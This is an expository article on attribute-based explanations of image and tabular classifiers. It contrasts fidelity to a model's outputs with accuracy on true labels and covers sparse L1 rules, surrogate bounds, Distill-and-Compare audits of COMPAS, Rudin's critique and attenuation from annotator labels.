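# Explaining a model with human-labelled attributes: fidelity, accuracy and the gap between them

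## Attribute-based explanations and how they are scored

An attribute-based explanation describes how a classifier behaves in terms of properties a person can name and check in an input, such as the presence of a bed in a photograph. It is usually a list of these properties, each with a positive or negative weight. Researchers build these lists because a modern image classifier computes its output from millions of learned numbers, none of which has a meaning a reader could look up. The properties are called "concepts" in many recent papers; "attributes" is the older term.

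The lists are easy to read but hard to judge. A list may predict the correct class of nearly every image and still misdescribe the classifier, while one that reproduces the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes, may do badly at predicting the correct class. Much of the difficulty arises because the attribute values come from annotators and describe what is in the photograph, whereas the classifier's output may depend on something else.

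### A bedroom and its explanation

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, give the example of a photograph that a scene classifier classifies as "bedroom". The explanation lists 37 attributes, starting with bed +4.2, coffee table −1.5, sky +1.3 and sofa −1.3, and ending with flower −0.1.

The classifier is a ResNet18, a fairly small image network trained on the Places365 collection to choose among 365 kinds of scene. Most of its layers turn the pixels into a vector of several hundred numbers, called features. A final linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, using learned weights, and the network outputs the class with the highest total. The training photographs were labelled with scene names but not with attributes such as whether they contained a bed, and the features have no names.

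The attribute labels come from a probe dataset, a collection of images labelled with the attributes present in each. In ADE20k, which has 19,733 images, annotators marked the objects and parts of objects in each picture, so every image has a string of ones and zeros recording, for example, that a bed is present and a sofa is absent. The probe dataset is seldom the data on which the classifier was trained, because few datasets have attribute labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues remark that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by availability. The choice can change the explanation. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal, another probe dataset, but in only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. For the same network, the explanation of the class "corn field" has "dog" among its top attributes when it is fitted on Pascal but not when it is fitted on ADE20k.

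To produce a list, the researchers run the classifier on the probe images, note the class it outputs for each, and fit a logistic regression that predicts this output from the attribute labels. For a given class the regression computes

score(x) = b + w₁A₁(x) + w₂A₂(x) + … + w_K A_K(x),

where A_k(x) is 1 if annotators marked attribute k in image x and 0 if they did not, w_k is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. A photograph with a bed, a windowpane, a cushion and a chair collects 4.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 4.6 towards "bedroom". A studio flat with a bed, a sofa, a coffee table and a television collects only 0.5; take away the bed and the sum is −3.7. If the regression separates one class from all the rest, a weight of 4.2 means that a bed multiplies the odds of "bedroom" by e^4.2, or about 67, while a sofa divides them by about 3.7.

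These weights describe the regression. They don't show whether the network itself responds to beds, because the regression was fitted to labels and outputs, without using the network's intermediate features. Bedrooms also contain pillows and bedside lamps, and if the network relied on those, the regression would still put a large weight on "bed". The weights can also be odd, as with the +1.3 for sky, which few people would name as a mark of a bedroom.

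With hundreds of candidate attributes, an ordinary regression would give nearly all of them some weight. The usual remedy is an L1 penalty, which changes the quantity that the fit minimises to

Σᵢ loss(ŷᵢ, rule(A(xᵢ))) + λ Σₖ |wₖ|.

The first term grows with the disagreement between the rule and the model's outputs ŷᵢ, and the second adds λ for every unit of weight, positive or negative. The second term can make weights exactly zero. Suppose there is a single attribute and the loss without the penalty is ½(w − a)², which is smallest at w = a. The minimum of ½(w − a)² + λ|w| is at a − λ if a is above λ, at a + λ if a is below −λ, and at zero otherwise. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 4.7 shrinks to 4.2 and a weight of 0.3 becomes zero. A penalty on the squared weight, ½λw², would only shrink the 0.3 to 0.2, because its slope falls to zero as the weight approaches zero, while the slope of the L1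 penalty stays at λ in size. The logistic loss has no such simple solution, but the same condition applies, so an attribute enters the rule only if moving its weight away from zero initially reduces the loss by more than λ per unit of weight.

The result is a sparse rule, a linear model over attributes in which most weights are zero. A larger λ gives a shorter rule. However, a zero weight is only weak evidence that the network ignores an attribute. If beds and pillows nearly always appear together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other even when the network's output depends on both.

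### Labels or estimates, model or truth

For an input x, y is the true class and ŷ is the class that the model outputs. A(x) is the vector of attribute labels from annotators. Â(x) is the vector of estimates that a model computes for the same attributes from x, usually as scores or probabilities. For example, the estimate for "bed" might be 0.74 where an annotator would put 1. A rule can take either A(x) or Â(x) as its input and have either ŷ or y as its target.

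The bedroom list predicts the model's output from labels. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fits the same kind of L1 rule, then adds unnamed features to cover what the labels miss. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) also predicts the model's output but starts from the model's features. It learns a direction in the feature space for each attribute and expresses the class score as a weighted sum of the image's values along those directions, plus a remainder.

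A sparse task model is a sparse regression that predicts the true class, such as the scene name that a person chose, from attribute labels. It need not involve a neural network, and its weights describe, for example, bedrooms rather than any particular classifier of bedrooms. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) also uses the true class as the target, but it trains a network to estimate the attributes first and then compute the class from those estimates alone.

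| Input to the rule | Target: the model's output ŷ | Target: the true class y |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels A(x) | Explanation from labels (ELUDE) | Sparse task model (L1 regression from labels to class) |
| Attribute estimates Â(x) | Explanation from the model's estimates (Interpretable Basis Decomposition) | Concept bottleneck model |

Some methods span more than one cell of the table above. In one of the training schemes of Koh and colleagues, the class rule learns from labels but receives estimates at test time, a mismatch that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists among the scheme's drawbacks. Bottleneck models are also unusual because the rule is the last stage of the model. Its output from the estimates is ŷ, so there is no second system whose agreement with it could be measured. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*,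 therefore place bottleneck models with the methods that match a model's output. Their classification is more detailed than the table. It distinguishes inputs that are yes/no labels, probabilities or unbounded scores, and targets that are all the class scores or only the predicted class.

### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation gives the same output as the model. Task accuracy is the share on which a predictor gives the true class. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes f_R for the function that the rules compute, f_N for the network's and h for the correct one, which gives

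fidelity = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)],
accuracy = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)],

with x drawn from a test set. Imagine a classifier that gets 60 scenes in 100 right. A rule that reproduces its every output has a fidelity of 100% and a task accuracy of 60%. A rule that gives the true class every time has the same two figures the other way round. When outputs are numbers instead of classes, fidelity is the share of their variance that the explanation reproduces: one minus the sum of squared differences between explanation and model, divided by the sum of squared deviations of the model's outputs from their mean.

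A fidelity score is hard to interpret without a baseline and a ceiling. If a classifier outputs "home or hotel" for half of the probe images, a rule that gives this answer for every image reaches 50% fidelity. It may also be impossible for any linear rule to reach 100% on that dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues check this in ELUDE by fitting a new linear layer to the model's outputs on the probe images, using all of the model's own features as input. The fidelity of that layer is the fidelity ceiling, which is a fairer standard than 100% for a short list of attributes.

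Attribute accuracy is the share of attribute estimates that match the labels. It can be high even when the model often predicts the wrong class. Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. In the version whose class predictor was trained on the attribute labels, the average attribute error was 3.4%, or about four wrong attributes per photograph, yet the model named the wrong species for 24.0% of the photographs. High task accuracy also does not show that the attributes are informative. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) constructs a case in which the attribute labels are useless for predicting the class, but the estimates still predict it accurately because they carry extra information about the class, an effect researchers call leakage.

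Faithfulness is harder to establish. An explanation is faithful if it names what the model's computation depends on. Suppose the bedroom classifier responds only to pillows, and pillows and beds always occur together in the probe photographs. The rule "bedroom if there is a bed" then has perfect fidelity but names the wrong object. A photograph of a bed without pillows would expose the error, but the probe dataset has none. Suppose instead that the classifier responds to beds, curtains, wallpaper and a dozen other things. A rule that contains only "bed" correctly names one thing the output depends on, but it may still disagree with the model on most images.

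Some papers use "faithfulness" differently. In UFO, Ramaswamy and colleagues use it to mean how closely an explanation mimics the model's outputs, which is fidelity under the definitions above. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) starts from the idea that an explanation should accurately reflect the model, and splits this into two probabilities. Consistency is the chance that two inputs with the same explanation also receive the same prediction. Sufficiency is the chance that an input to which an explanation applies receives the same prediction, even if the method gave that input a different explanation. For example, if "contains a zebra" explains why one landscape is classified as savannah, other landscapes with a zebra should be classified as savannah too. Both probabilities depend on which inputs turn up in practice, and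 both can be measured from the model's outputs alone. The pillow classifier would therefore pass, because every probe photograph with a bed gets the same prediction.

### From surrogate trees to named attributes

Researchers were scoring explanations by fidelity before deep learning. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the network provides the answers to be learned. They soon presented a program, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN produces a decision tree with at most 15 internal nodes, which serves as a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. The network labels the original training examples and as many artificial ones as TREPAN requests, so that each split in the tree is based on at least 1,000 examples.

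The two researchers reported fidelity and accuracy side by side. On a heart-disease dataset, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases (fidelity) and gave the correct class for 81.8% (accuracy). The network's accuracy was 84.5%, and a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data had an accuracy of 71.0%. On a task with DNA sequences, the tree's accuracy was higher than its fidelity, at 87.6% and 85.7%.

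TREPAN needed no annotators because a table of patient data already has named columns. For text and images, someone has to choose the attributes an explanation will use. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose the presence or absence of words, and of contiguous patches of similar pixels. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one input with some words or patches removed, records the model's output for each, and fits a sparse linear rule that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The result is a short weighted list for a single prediction. They claim only local fidelity for it, meaning that it agrees with the model near that input. In one test, they applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The list for one post gave weight to "Posting",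 "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

Patches of pixels cannot explain every decision. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", where no single patch is responsible. An attribute such as "sepia-toned" would explain the decision if someone had labelled it, and from 2017 several methods for image networks used labelled attributes in their explanations. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names individual hidden units after the attributes that best match their activity. The match can be loose. When Ramaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet18 scene classifier for UFO, one unit was named "bed" with an overlap score of 0.15, meaning that the region where the unit was active and the region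 that annotators had marked as bed shared 15% of their combined area. This was among the ten best matches in the layer.

TCAV, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), lets an analyst define an attribute with a set of example images after the model has been trained, and measures how sensitive a class prediction is to that attribute. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (2018) calculates how much each attribute contributes to a prediction.

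Classifiers that use attributes to make decisions have a separate and slightly longer history. Koh and colleagues trace theirs to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals, which end-to-end networks soon surpassed in accuracy. Those early systems also needed attribute labels for every training image. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on paired images and text have since removed that need, because they can score a photograph against the word "bed" without an annotator. The attribute values in such a classifier are therefore estimates from the start.

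## Matching the model or matching the truth

Before fitting a rule to attribute labels, a researcher has to choose whether it should predict the model's output ŷ or the true class y. Everything else, including the photographs, the labels and the penalty, can stay the same. The choice depends on whether the researcher wants to learn about the classifier or about bedrooms.

If the classifier mistakes hospital wards for bedrooms, a good rule for its output ŷ makes the same mistake, and scoring the rule against the true labels would penalise it for describing the model correctly. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) treats fidelity as more relevant than accuracy when the goal is to approximate a black box, a model whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. Similarly, a student who asks why an essay-marking program gave a low mark needs a rule for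 the program's marks, whatever a human examiner would have given. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) interprets its surrogates for such a program only after checking their R², the share of variance in the program's marks that they reproduce. The values ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, which leaves between 5% and 19% of the variance unexplained.

Several accurate models of the same data can also need different explanations. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulates credit scores from a known formula, trains five kinds of model to low error, and applies SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than the number of missed payments (25 against 24 points). The random forest keeps this order (24 against 22.4), but one of the neural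 networks reverses it (22.6 against 25.4). The network's explanation would mislead an analyst who wanted to learn the formula, even if it described the network perfectly.

### How far fidelity limits accuracy

With two classes, a rule that disagrees with a wrong model must be right. This makes it possible to work out how accurate the rule can be from the model's accuracy a and the rule's fidelity φ. Let p be the share of inputs on which the model is right and the rule agrees with it. The model is wrong on a share 1 − a, and the rule agrees with it on φ − p of those, so the rule corrects the model on 1 − a − (φ − p). Adding the two ways of being right gives

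rule accuracy = 2p + 1 − a − φ.

The share p can't exceed a or φ. Nor can it be less than zero or less than a + φ − 1, because the cases where the model is right and the cases where the rule agrees must overlap by at least that much. Putting in the extreme values gives

|a + φ − 1| ≤ rule accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − φ|.

If a model is 90% accurate and a rule has 85% fidelity to it, the rule's accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The counts below show both extremes for 100 photographs.

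| | Rule accuracy 75% | Rule accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, rule agrees | 75 | 85 |
| Model right, rule disagrees | 15 | 5 |
| Model wrong, rule agrees | 10 | 0 |
| Model wrong, rule disagrees | 0 | 10 |

The rule with 95% accuracy is more accurate than the model but disagrees with it on all ten of its errors, so someone trying to find out why the model goes wrong would learn nothing from the rule. The rule with 75% accuracy reproduces all ten errors. Both rules have a fidelity of 85%, so researchers need to report fidelity on the model's errors separately. If a rule with this fidelity agreed with the model equally often on its errors and on its correct answers, the rule's accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%.

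In two-class tasks a reader can recover the missing figure from three that papers often publish. Writing r for the rule's accuracy and solving for the share of errors on which the rule agrees gives

fidelity on the model's errors = (1 + φ − a − r) / (2(1 − a)).

Craven and Shavlik published all three figures for their heart-disease tree. If the only two classes were disease and no disease, the tree reproduced about 90% of the network's errors and 95% of its correct answers, so it is a fair description of both.

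The formula fails with more than two classes, because the rule and the model can give different wrong answers. The upper limit on the rule's accuracy stays the same, but the lower limit becomes a + φ − 1, or zero if that is negative. For a classifier with 365 scene classes, the researcher has to count how often the rule agrees with the model's errors.

Published fidelity scores can differ widely between a model's correct and wrong predictions. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (2021) scores verbal rules, such as "has a five-carbon ring", that explain why a model classes a molecule as mutagenic or not. Average fidelity was 0.96 for molecules correctly classed as mutagenic and 0.66 for those wrongly classed as mutagenic. For the nonmutagenic class, the figures were 0.82 and 0.44. The paper treats the drop as a strength, on the grounds that an explanation should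 not support a wrong prediction. That is reasonable if the user wants a warning that a prediction may be wrong. But the drop makes the explanations less useful to someone who wants to know what led the model to its wrong answers, because fidelity is lowest for those answers.

Similar bounds apply to numerical outputs. A surrogate's root-mean-square error against the truth is at most the sum of the model's error against the truth and the surrogate's error against the model, and at least the difference between those two errors. *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) proves a probabilistic version for surrogates that approximate the model near a given input. In each case, high fidelity guarantees high accuracy only if the model is accurate, and even then the range of possible accuracy can be wide.

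### When the two rules have the same weights

A researcher may care less about the scores than about the list of weights. For rules fitted by least squares there is an exact expression for how much the weights change with the target. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the attributes. The weights for the model's output are Σ⁻¹Cov(A, ŷ) and those for the truth are Σ⁻¹Cov(A, y), where each covariance is a list with one entry per attribute. Subtracting gives

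w(model) − w(truth) = Σ⁻¹Cov(A, ŷ − y).

The model's error is ŷ − y, so the two rules have the same weights exactly when this error is uncorrelated with every attribute.

Suppose a rule has "bed" as its only attribute, with "bedroom" coded as 1 and any other scene as 0. Of the photographs with a bed, 80% show bedrooms, but the model labels 90% of them "bedroom". Of the photographs without a bed, 4% show bedrooms, and the model labels 4% "bedroom". With a single yes/no attribute, the least-squares weight is the average for photographs with the attribute minus the average for those without it. The weight is therefore 0.76 when the rule is fitted to the true scenes and 0.86 when it is fitted to the model's outputs. The second weight is 0.10 higher because the model calls too many rooms with beds "bedroom".

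Equal weights do not show that a model is accurate. If the model misclassified ten wards as bedrooms and ten bedrooms as wards in every hundred photographs with a bed, the errors would cancel and the weight for the model would stay at 0.76. The attribute "bed" cannot distinguish the two kinds of mistake. An attribute such as "medical equipment" might, and adding it to the rule would then make the two sets of weights differ.

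Training tends to make the two sets of weights similar. If a model's final linear layer minimises squared error, its errors on the training data are uncorrelated with each of its features, since otherwise slightly changing that feature's weight would reduce the error further. The errors are then also uncorrelated with any attribute that is a weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression has the same property when ŷ is the predicted probability. The property is not guaranteed on a probe dataset with different photographs, or for an attribute that the features do not encode. With the L1 penalty and logistic loss of the bedroom example, the identity is only a guide, because a small change in correlation can add an attribute to the list or remove one.

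### A surrogate that copies well and predicts badly

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured the gap between fidelity and accuracy on three regression tasks. The inputs were numerical columns instead of attribute labels, but the choice between fitting the outcomes and fitting a model's predictions was the same. For each task, he trained a small neural network and fitted two linear models, one to the outcomes and the other, the surrogate, to the network's predictions. He calls the surrogate's fidelity, measured as R², the linearity score.

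An artificial task served as a check. Its outcome was x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4, a curve that no straight line follows. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while the surrogate and the linear model fitted directly to the outcome both scored about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity was also about −0.01. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but an R² of only 0.67 on the real costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the direct linear fit. The surrogate therefore matched the network closely but predicted real costs less accurately than the direct linear fit.

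Part of this result is guaranteed. Let f be the network, g the surrogate and d the direct fit. If both lines are least-squares fits on the same sample, the remainder y − d is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, including g − d. The squared errors then add up:

mean (y − g)² = mean (y − d)² + mean (g − d)².

On that sample the surrogate can never be more accurate than the direct fit, however good the network is, so only the size of the gap is informative. By the weight identity, g − d is the best linear fit to the network's error, f − y. In the insurance task, the mean square of g − d would be 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance of the costs. The network's squared error is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 of that variance. About 85% of the squared error would be linear in the inputs, and subtracting a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98.

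A network with two hidden layers should easily learn such a correction during training. The fidelity figure makes the result look odder. The direct fit leaves 0.22 of the variance in costs unexplained, which is the nonlinear part. After the linear correction, the network would leave only 0.02 unexplained, so the nonlinear part of its predictions must have a variance of at least (√0.22 − √0.02)², or 0.107. A fidelity of 0.92 means that this part is 8% of the variance in the predictions, so their total variance would have to be at least 0.107/0.08, or about 1.3 times that of the real costs. Rounding in the published figures could lower this to about 1.0, but predictions normally vary less than the outcomes.

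These inferences hold if both linear models include a constant, use the same inputs and minimise squared error, and if all the scores come from the sample used to fit the models. Eshbaugh does not describe how he divided the data, but the score of −0.01 in the artificial task suggests that he scored the models on held-out data, since a least-squares line with a constant cannot score below zero on the sample used to fit it. On held-out data the equation is only approximate, and a small or unusual test set could account for some of the gap. The insurance result is still a valid example of high fidelity with lower accuracy, but a gap of 0.11 should not be taken as typical without a replication.

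Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it in that range and in the top and bottom tenths. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth, but fell to 0.289 in the bottom tenth. In the middle range, the surrogate's root-mean-square error was 0.199 higher than the network's, which was 0.519. In the top tenth, the network's error rose to 0.927 and the surrogate's was 0.086 lower. Fidelity gave no sign that the network had become the worse predictor, because it compares the surrogate's predictions with the network's and not with real prices.

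Other evidence suggests that the gap is often small. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned explanations back into predictors and scored them against both targets. One method, partial dependence, draws a curve for each input showing the model's average prediction as that input changes. To make a prediction, they added up the curves' values at the given inputs, fitting only a constant. They did the same with curves built from SHAP contributions. The test covered four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets.

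The accuracy measure on the classification tasks was AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917. An additive model (a sum of one curve per input) fitted directly to the outcomes scored 0.900, the SHAP predictor 0.895, partial dependence 0.890 and an ordinary linear model 0.883. LIME came last at 0.845. It was also the worst at reproducing the black boxes, with an R² of 0.540 against 0.798 for SHAP. SHAP's additive description of the black boxes was thus almost as accurate as the additive model fitted to the data. However, AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a surrogate that exaggerated every difference between cases would lose R² but keep its AUC.

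Li makes a claim that seems to contradict Eshbaugh's, namely that the fidelity of an explanation limits how badly a model guided by it can perform. The theorem is

L(f_E) − L(f\*) ≤ 2B √(½ φ_KL(d(E, E_S))).

Here L is expected loss, f\* is the best available model, f_E is the model guided by explanation E, and B is the largest possible loss. The distance from E to E_S, which Li calls the ground-truth explanation, is d, and φ_KL is an increasing function that starts at zero. In the proof, Li treats the explanation as a guess at the data distribution. A model that is optimal for the guess loses at most 2B times the total variation distance between the guess and the real distribution, and a standard inequality bounds that distance by the square root above. Li assumes that an explanation close to the ground truth leads to a guess close to the real distribution.

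The contradiction disappears because Li and Eshbaugh define fidelity differently. Li defines it as closeness to the true relation between inputs and outcomes, and Eshbaugh as closeness to a model's predictions. Li's proof would still work if a model's outputs replaced the outcomes throughout the theorem, but it would then bound the error in predicting the model. Li's experiment also concerns the true relation. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to predict simulated credit scores with and without an explanation of the formula behind them. Its root-mean-square error was 0.81 with the correct formula, 3.36 with 10% noise in the explanation, and 5.97 with no explanation. The noisy explanation was better than none, but the experiment did not test whether a faithful explanation of a poor model would have helped.

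### Fitting both and comparing them

An auditor can use the gap by fitting both rules. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for auditors who have a table of people with their black-box scores and later outcomes, but cannot run the black box on new cases. The method fits a mimic model to the scores and an outcome model to the outcomes. Both are additive models with a curve for each input, such as age, and sometimes a term for pairs of inputs. The method then subtracts the outcome model's curve for each input from the mimic model's. A positive difference at age 30, for example, means that the score assigns 30-year-olds more risk than the outcomes support. For a linear rule, this is the weight difference in the earlier identity, estimated one attribute at a time.

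The comparison is fair only if both models have the same form, use the same people and inputs, and are on the same scale. For the Chicago police's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, actual risk was nearly flat up to a score of 350 and then rose sharply. That bend could be mistaken for a disagreement about particular inputs, so Tan and colleagues first rescaled the score so that it was linear in the log odds of the outcome. They also calculated a confidence interval for each difference, to avoid treating sampling noise as a real difference.

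They tested the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon, which gave 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 each for two other circumstances. From 126,457 records with 40 inputs, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs zero. The second was a Chicago police score. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model gave importance to the unused inputs as well, so an auditor who had only that model would have been wrong about what the score depended on.

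Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. ProPublica had obtained the data through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. The mimic and outcome models were similar in how they treated the number of prior offences, but they differed on 18- and 19-year-olds. COMPAS assigned this group low risk, although their risk, judged by the outcomes, was among the highest. COMPAS also assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes supported. Tan and colleagues point out that past discrimination may have affected the outcomes too, so they are not a neutral standard.

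The COMPAS results are less secure than those for Chicago or New York because none of the mimic models copied the score well. Even a random forest was off by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. One possible reason is that COMPAS used information missing from the table. To test this, Tan and colleagues checked whether the mimic model and the outcome model made large errors on the same people, as they would if both lacked an input that affects both the score and the outcome. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and at or near zero for the other scores. A missing input correlated with race could explain some of the difference between the racial groups.

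### Explaining the black box or replacing it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against building a rule to predict the model's output ŷ for decisions about bail or medical treatment. An explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong about the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and in her view neither the explanation nor the model then deserves trust.

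The 10% is less damaging if the user can tell which cases it affects. Anyone who has the model's output for a case can run the rule on the same case and discard the explanation if the two disagree. A rule that matches the model's output but relies on attributes the model doesn't use is a harder problem. In Rudin's example, ProPublica analysed COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a rule containing race can reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never receives it. Rudin proposes calling such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

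Tan and colleagues deliberately include race in their mimic models. A score that never receives race as an input can still be biased, because other inputs carry the same information, and leaving race out of the mimic model would only make the bias harder to find. This is compatible with Rudin's criticism if the reader takes a weight on race to describe a pattern in the scores. The weight does not show that race is among the score's inputs or, when some of those inputs are missing from the table, what causes the pattern.

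Rudin wants developers to build a readable model for y and use it to make the decision. Her example is a list of three rules produced by the CORELS algorithm. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. She suggests a legal ban on black boxes for some decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least a duty to report how well interpretable models perform. Selbæk and Hammer's figures give her some support, since replacing the average black box with an additive model lowered AUC only from 0.917 to 0.900.

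This is good advice for a court or a hospital choosing a system, but it is of little use to an auditor, who usually cannot replace the model and examines decisions it has already made. The CORELS list cannot show whether COMPAS gave a particular group higher scores than its members' records justified. Rudin accepts part of this, since she sees policy as the only way around companies' interest in keeping models secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, also acknowledges that explanations of black boxes can be useful, for instance when one reveals that a network misclassified an object because it relied on a different part of the image.

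Her case is strongest for tables of data, whose columns already have meanings. For photographs, a replacement model that decides from attributes such as "bed" needs a value for each attribute in every new image, and no annotators will be there to label them.

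## Attribute values from annotators, from the model and from the reader

A rule over attributes needs a value for each attribute in each image, and in most of the methods so far, annotators supplied those values. Suppose a photograph shows a small room where coats and boxes cover most of the bed. The annotator sees the bed and enters a 1, but the classifier fails to detect it and outputs "storage room". Given the 1, the bedroom rule adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and may well predict the classifier's output incorrectly.

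Better weights would not solve this. If a second photograph has the same attribute labels but shows the bed in full view, and the classifier outputs "bedroom" for it, a rule that receives only labels has to give both photographs the same output and will be wrong about one of them. The best such rule gives each combination of labels v the class that the classifier outputs most often for it, so

highest fidelity from labels = Σᵥ P(A = v) · max_c P(ŷ = c | A = v).

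For numerical outputs, the best rule predicts the average output for each combination of labels, and its R² is Var(E[ŷ | A]) / Var(ŷ). No function of the labels, however complex, can have a higher R².

### Regressing an output on a label

A small example shows how much a rule can lose. Half of a set of photographs contain a bed. The model computes an estimate Â for "bed", which is 0.8 for half of the photographs and 0.2 for the other half. The estimate is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the photographs with an estimate of 0.8 do contain a bed, and 20% of those with an estimate of 0.2. For 100 photographs the counts are:

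| | Annotator marked a bed | Annotator marked no bed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| Estimate 0.2 | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the model's score for "bedroom", ŷ, equals the estimate Â. Regressing ŷ on Â then gives a weight of 1 and an R² of 1, which describes the model completely.

If we regress the same output on the label, the weight falls from 1 to 0.36. The average output is (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/50 = 0.68 for photographs with a bed and (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2)/50 = 0.32 for those without, so the rule is 0.32 + 0.36A. Every output lies 0.3 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance of the outputs is 0.09. Every prediction lies 0.18 from the mean, so the variance of the predictions is 0.0324. R² is therefore 0.0324/0.09, which is also 0.36. If the model instead output the class "bedroom" whenever its estimate exceeded 0.5, no rule based on the label could match it on more than 80 of the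 100 photographs.

The weight and R² are equal because the estimate is calibrated. Calibration means E[A | Â] = Â, from which it follows that Cov(A, Â) = Var(Â). The weight is then

Cov(A, Â) / Var(A) = Var(Â) / Var(A),

and R², the squared covariance divided by both variances, reduces to the same ratio. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. It occurs when a regression has to use a noisy version of the quantity that really determines the outcome. Here the noisy version is the label, even though the annotator is right about the bed, because the output depends on the estimate.

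If the model were overconfident and gave estimates of 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, with the same mistakes, the weight on the label would be 0.6 and R² would still be 0.36. A researcher who sees only labels and outputs can't correct the weight, because the correction depends on the scale of the model's estimates, which the regression didn't use.

With several attributes, attenuation can also change the order of their weights. For example, a model's output might be 2Â(bed) + Â(lamp). Beds and lamps each appear in half of the photographs, independently of each other, and both estimates are calibrated, but the model is much better at recognising lamps, with estimates of 0.95 and 0.05. The ratio of variances is 0.36 for beds and 0.81 for lamps. A regression on the labels gives "bed" a weight of 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 and "lamp" a weight of 0.81, so it ranks "lamp" first, although the bed estimate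 has twice as much weight in the model.

An attribute can also drop out of the explanation. In the earlier example, the model's output equals its bed estimate. Suppose the annotators also marked pillows, and pillows are present in exactly those photographs where the estimate is 0.8. The output is then 0.2 + 0.6 × pillow, with an R² of 1. "Pillow" gets all the weight and "bed" gets none, because the pillow label already accounts for all the variation in the output. Adding an L1 penalty doesn't change this. The covariance with the output is 0.15 for the pillow label and 0.09 for the bed label, so "pillow" enters the rule first as λ falls, and in this example the weight on "bed" stays at zero for every λ. From the labels and outputs alone, a researcher cannot tell whether the model detects beds by their pillows or by something else that is always present with the pillows.

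### Attributes that are harder to learn than the class

Attenuation would hardly matter if image networks estimated attributes almost perfectly. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether they do. They ran the probe images through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs, and fitted a logistic regression for each attribute to predict its labels from the network's features. They did this for Broden, which combines ADE20k, Pascal and two other datasets, and for the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They compared the results with how accurately the models being explained predicted scene and bird classes.

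The researchers used normalised average precision. Average precision is calculated by ranking all images by their score for an attribute. Precision at a given point in the ranking is the share of images up to that point that have the attribute, and average precision is the mean of these precisions at every point where an image with the attribute appears. Even a good detector would have low average precision on a rare attribute, so the researchers recalculated precision as if every attribute and class had the same frequency, 1 in 365 for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds.

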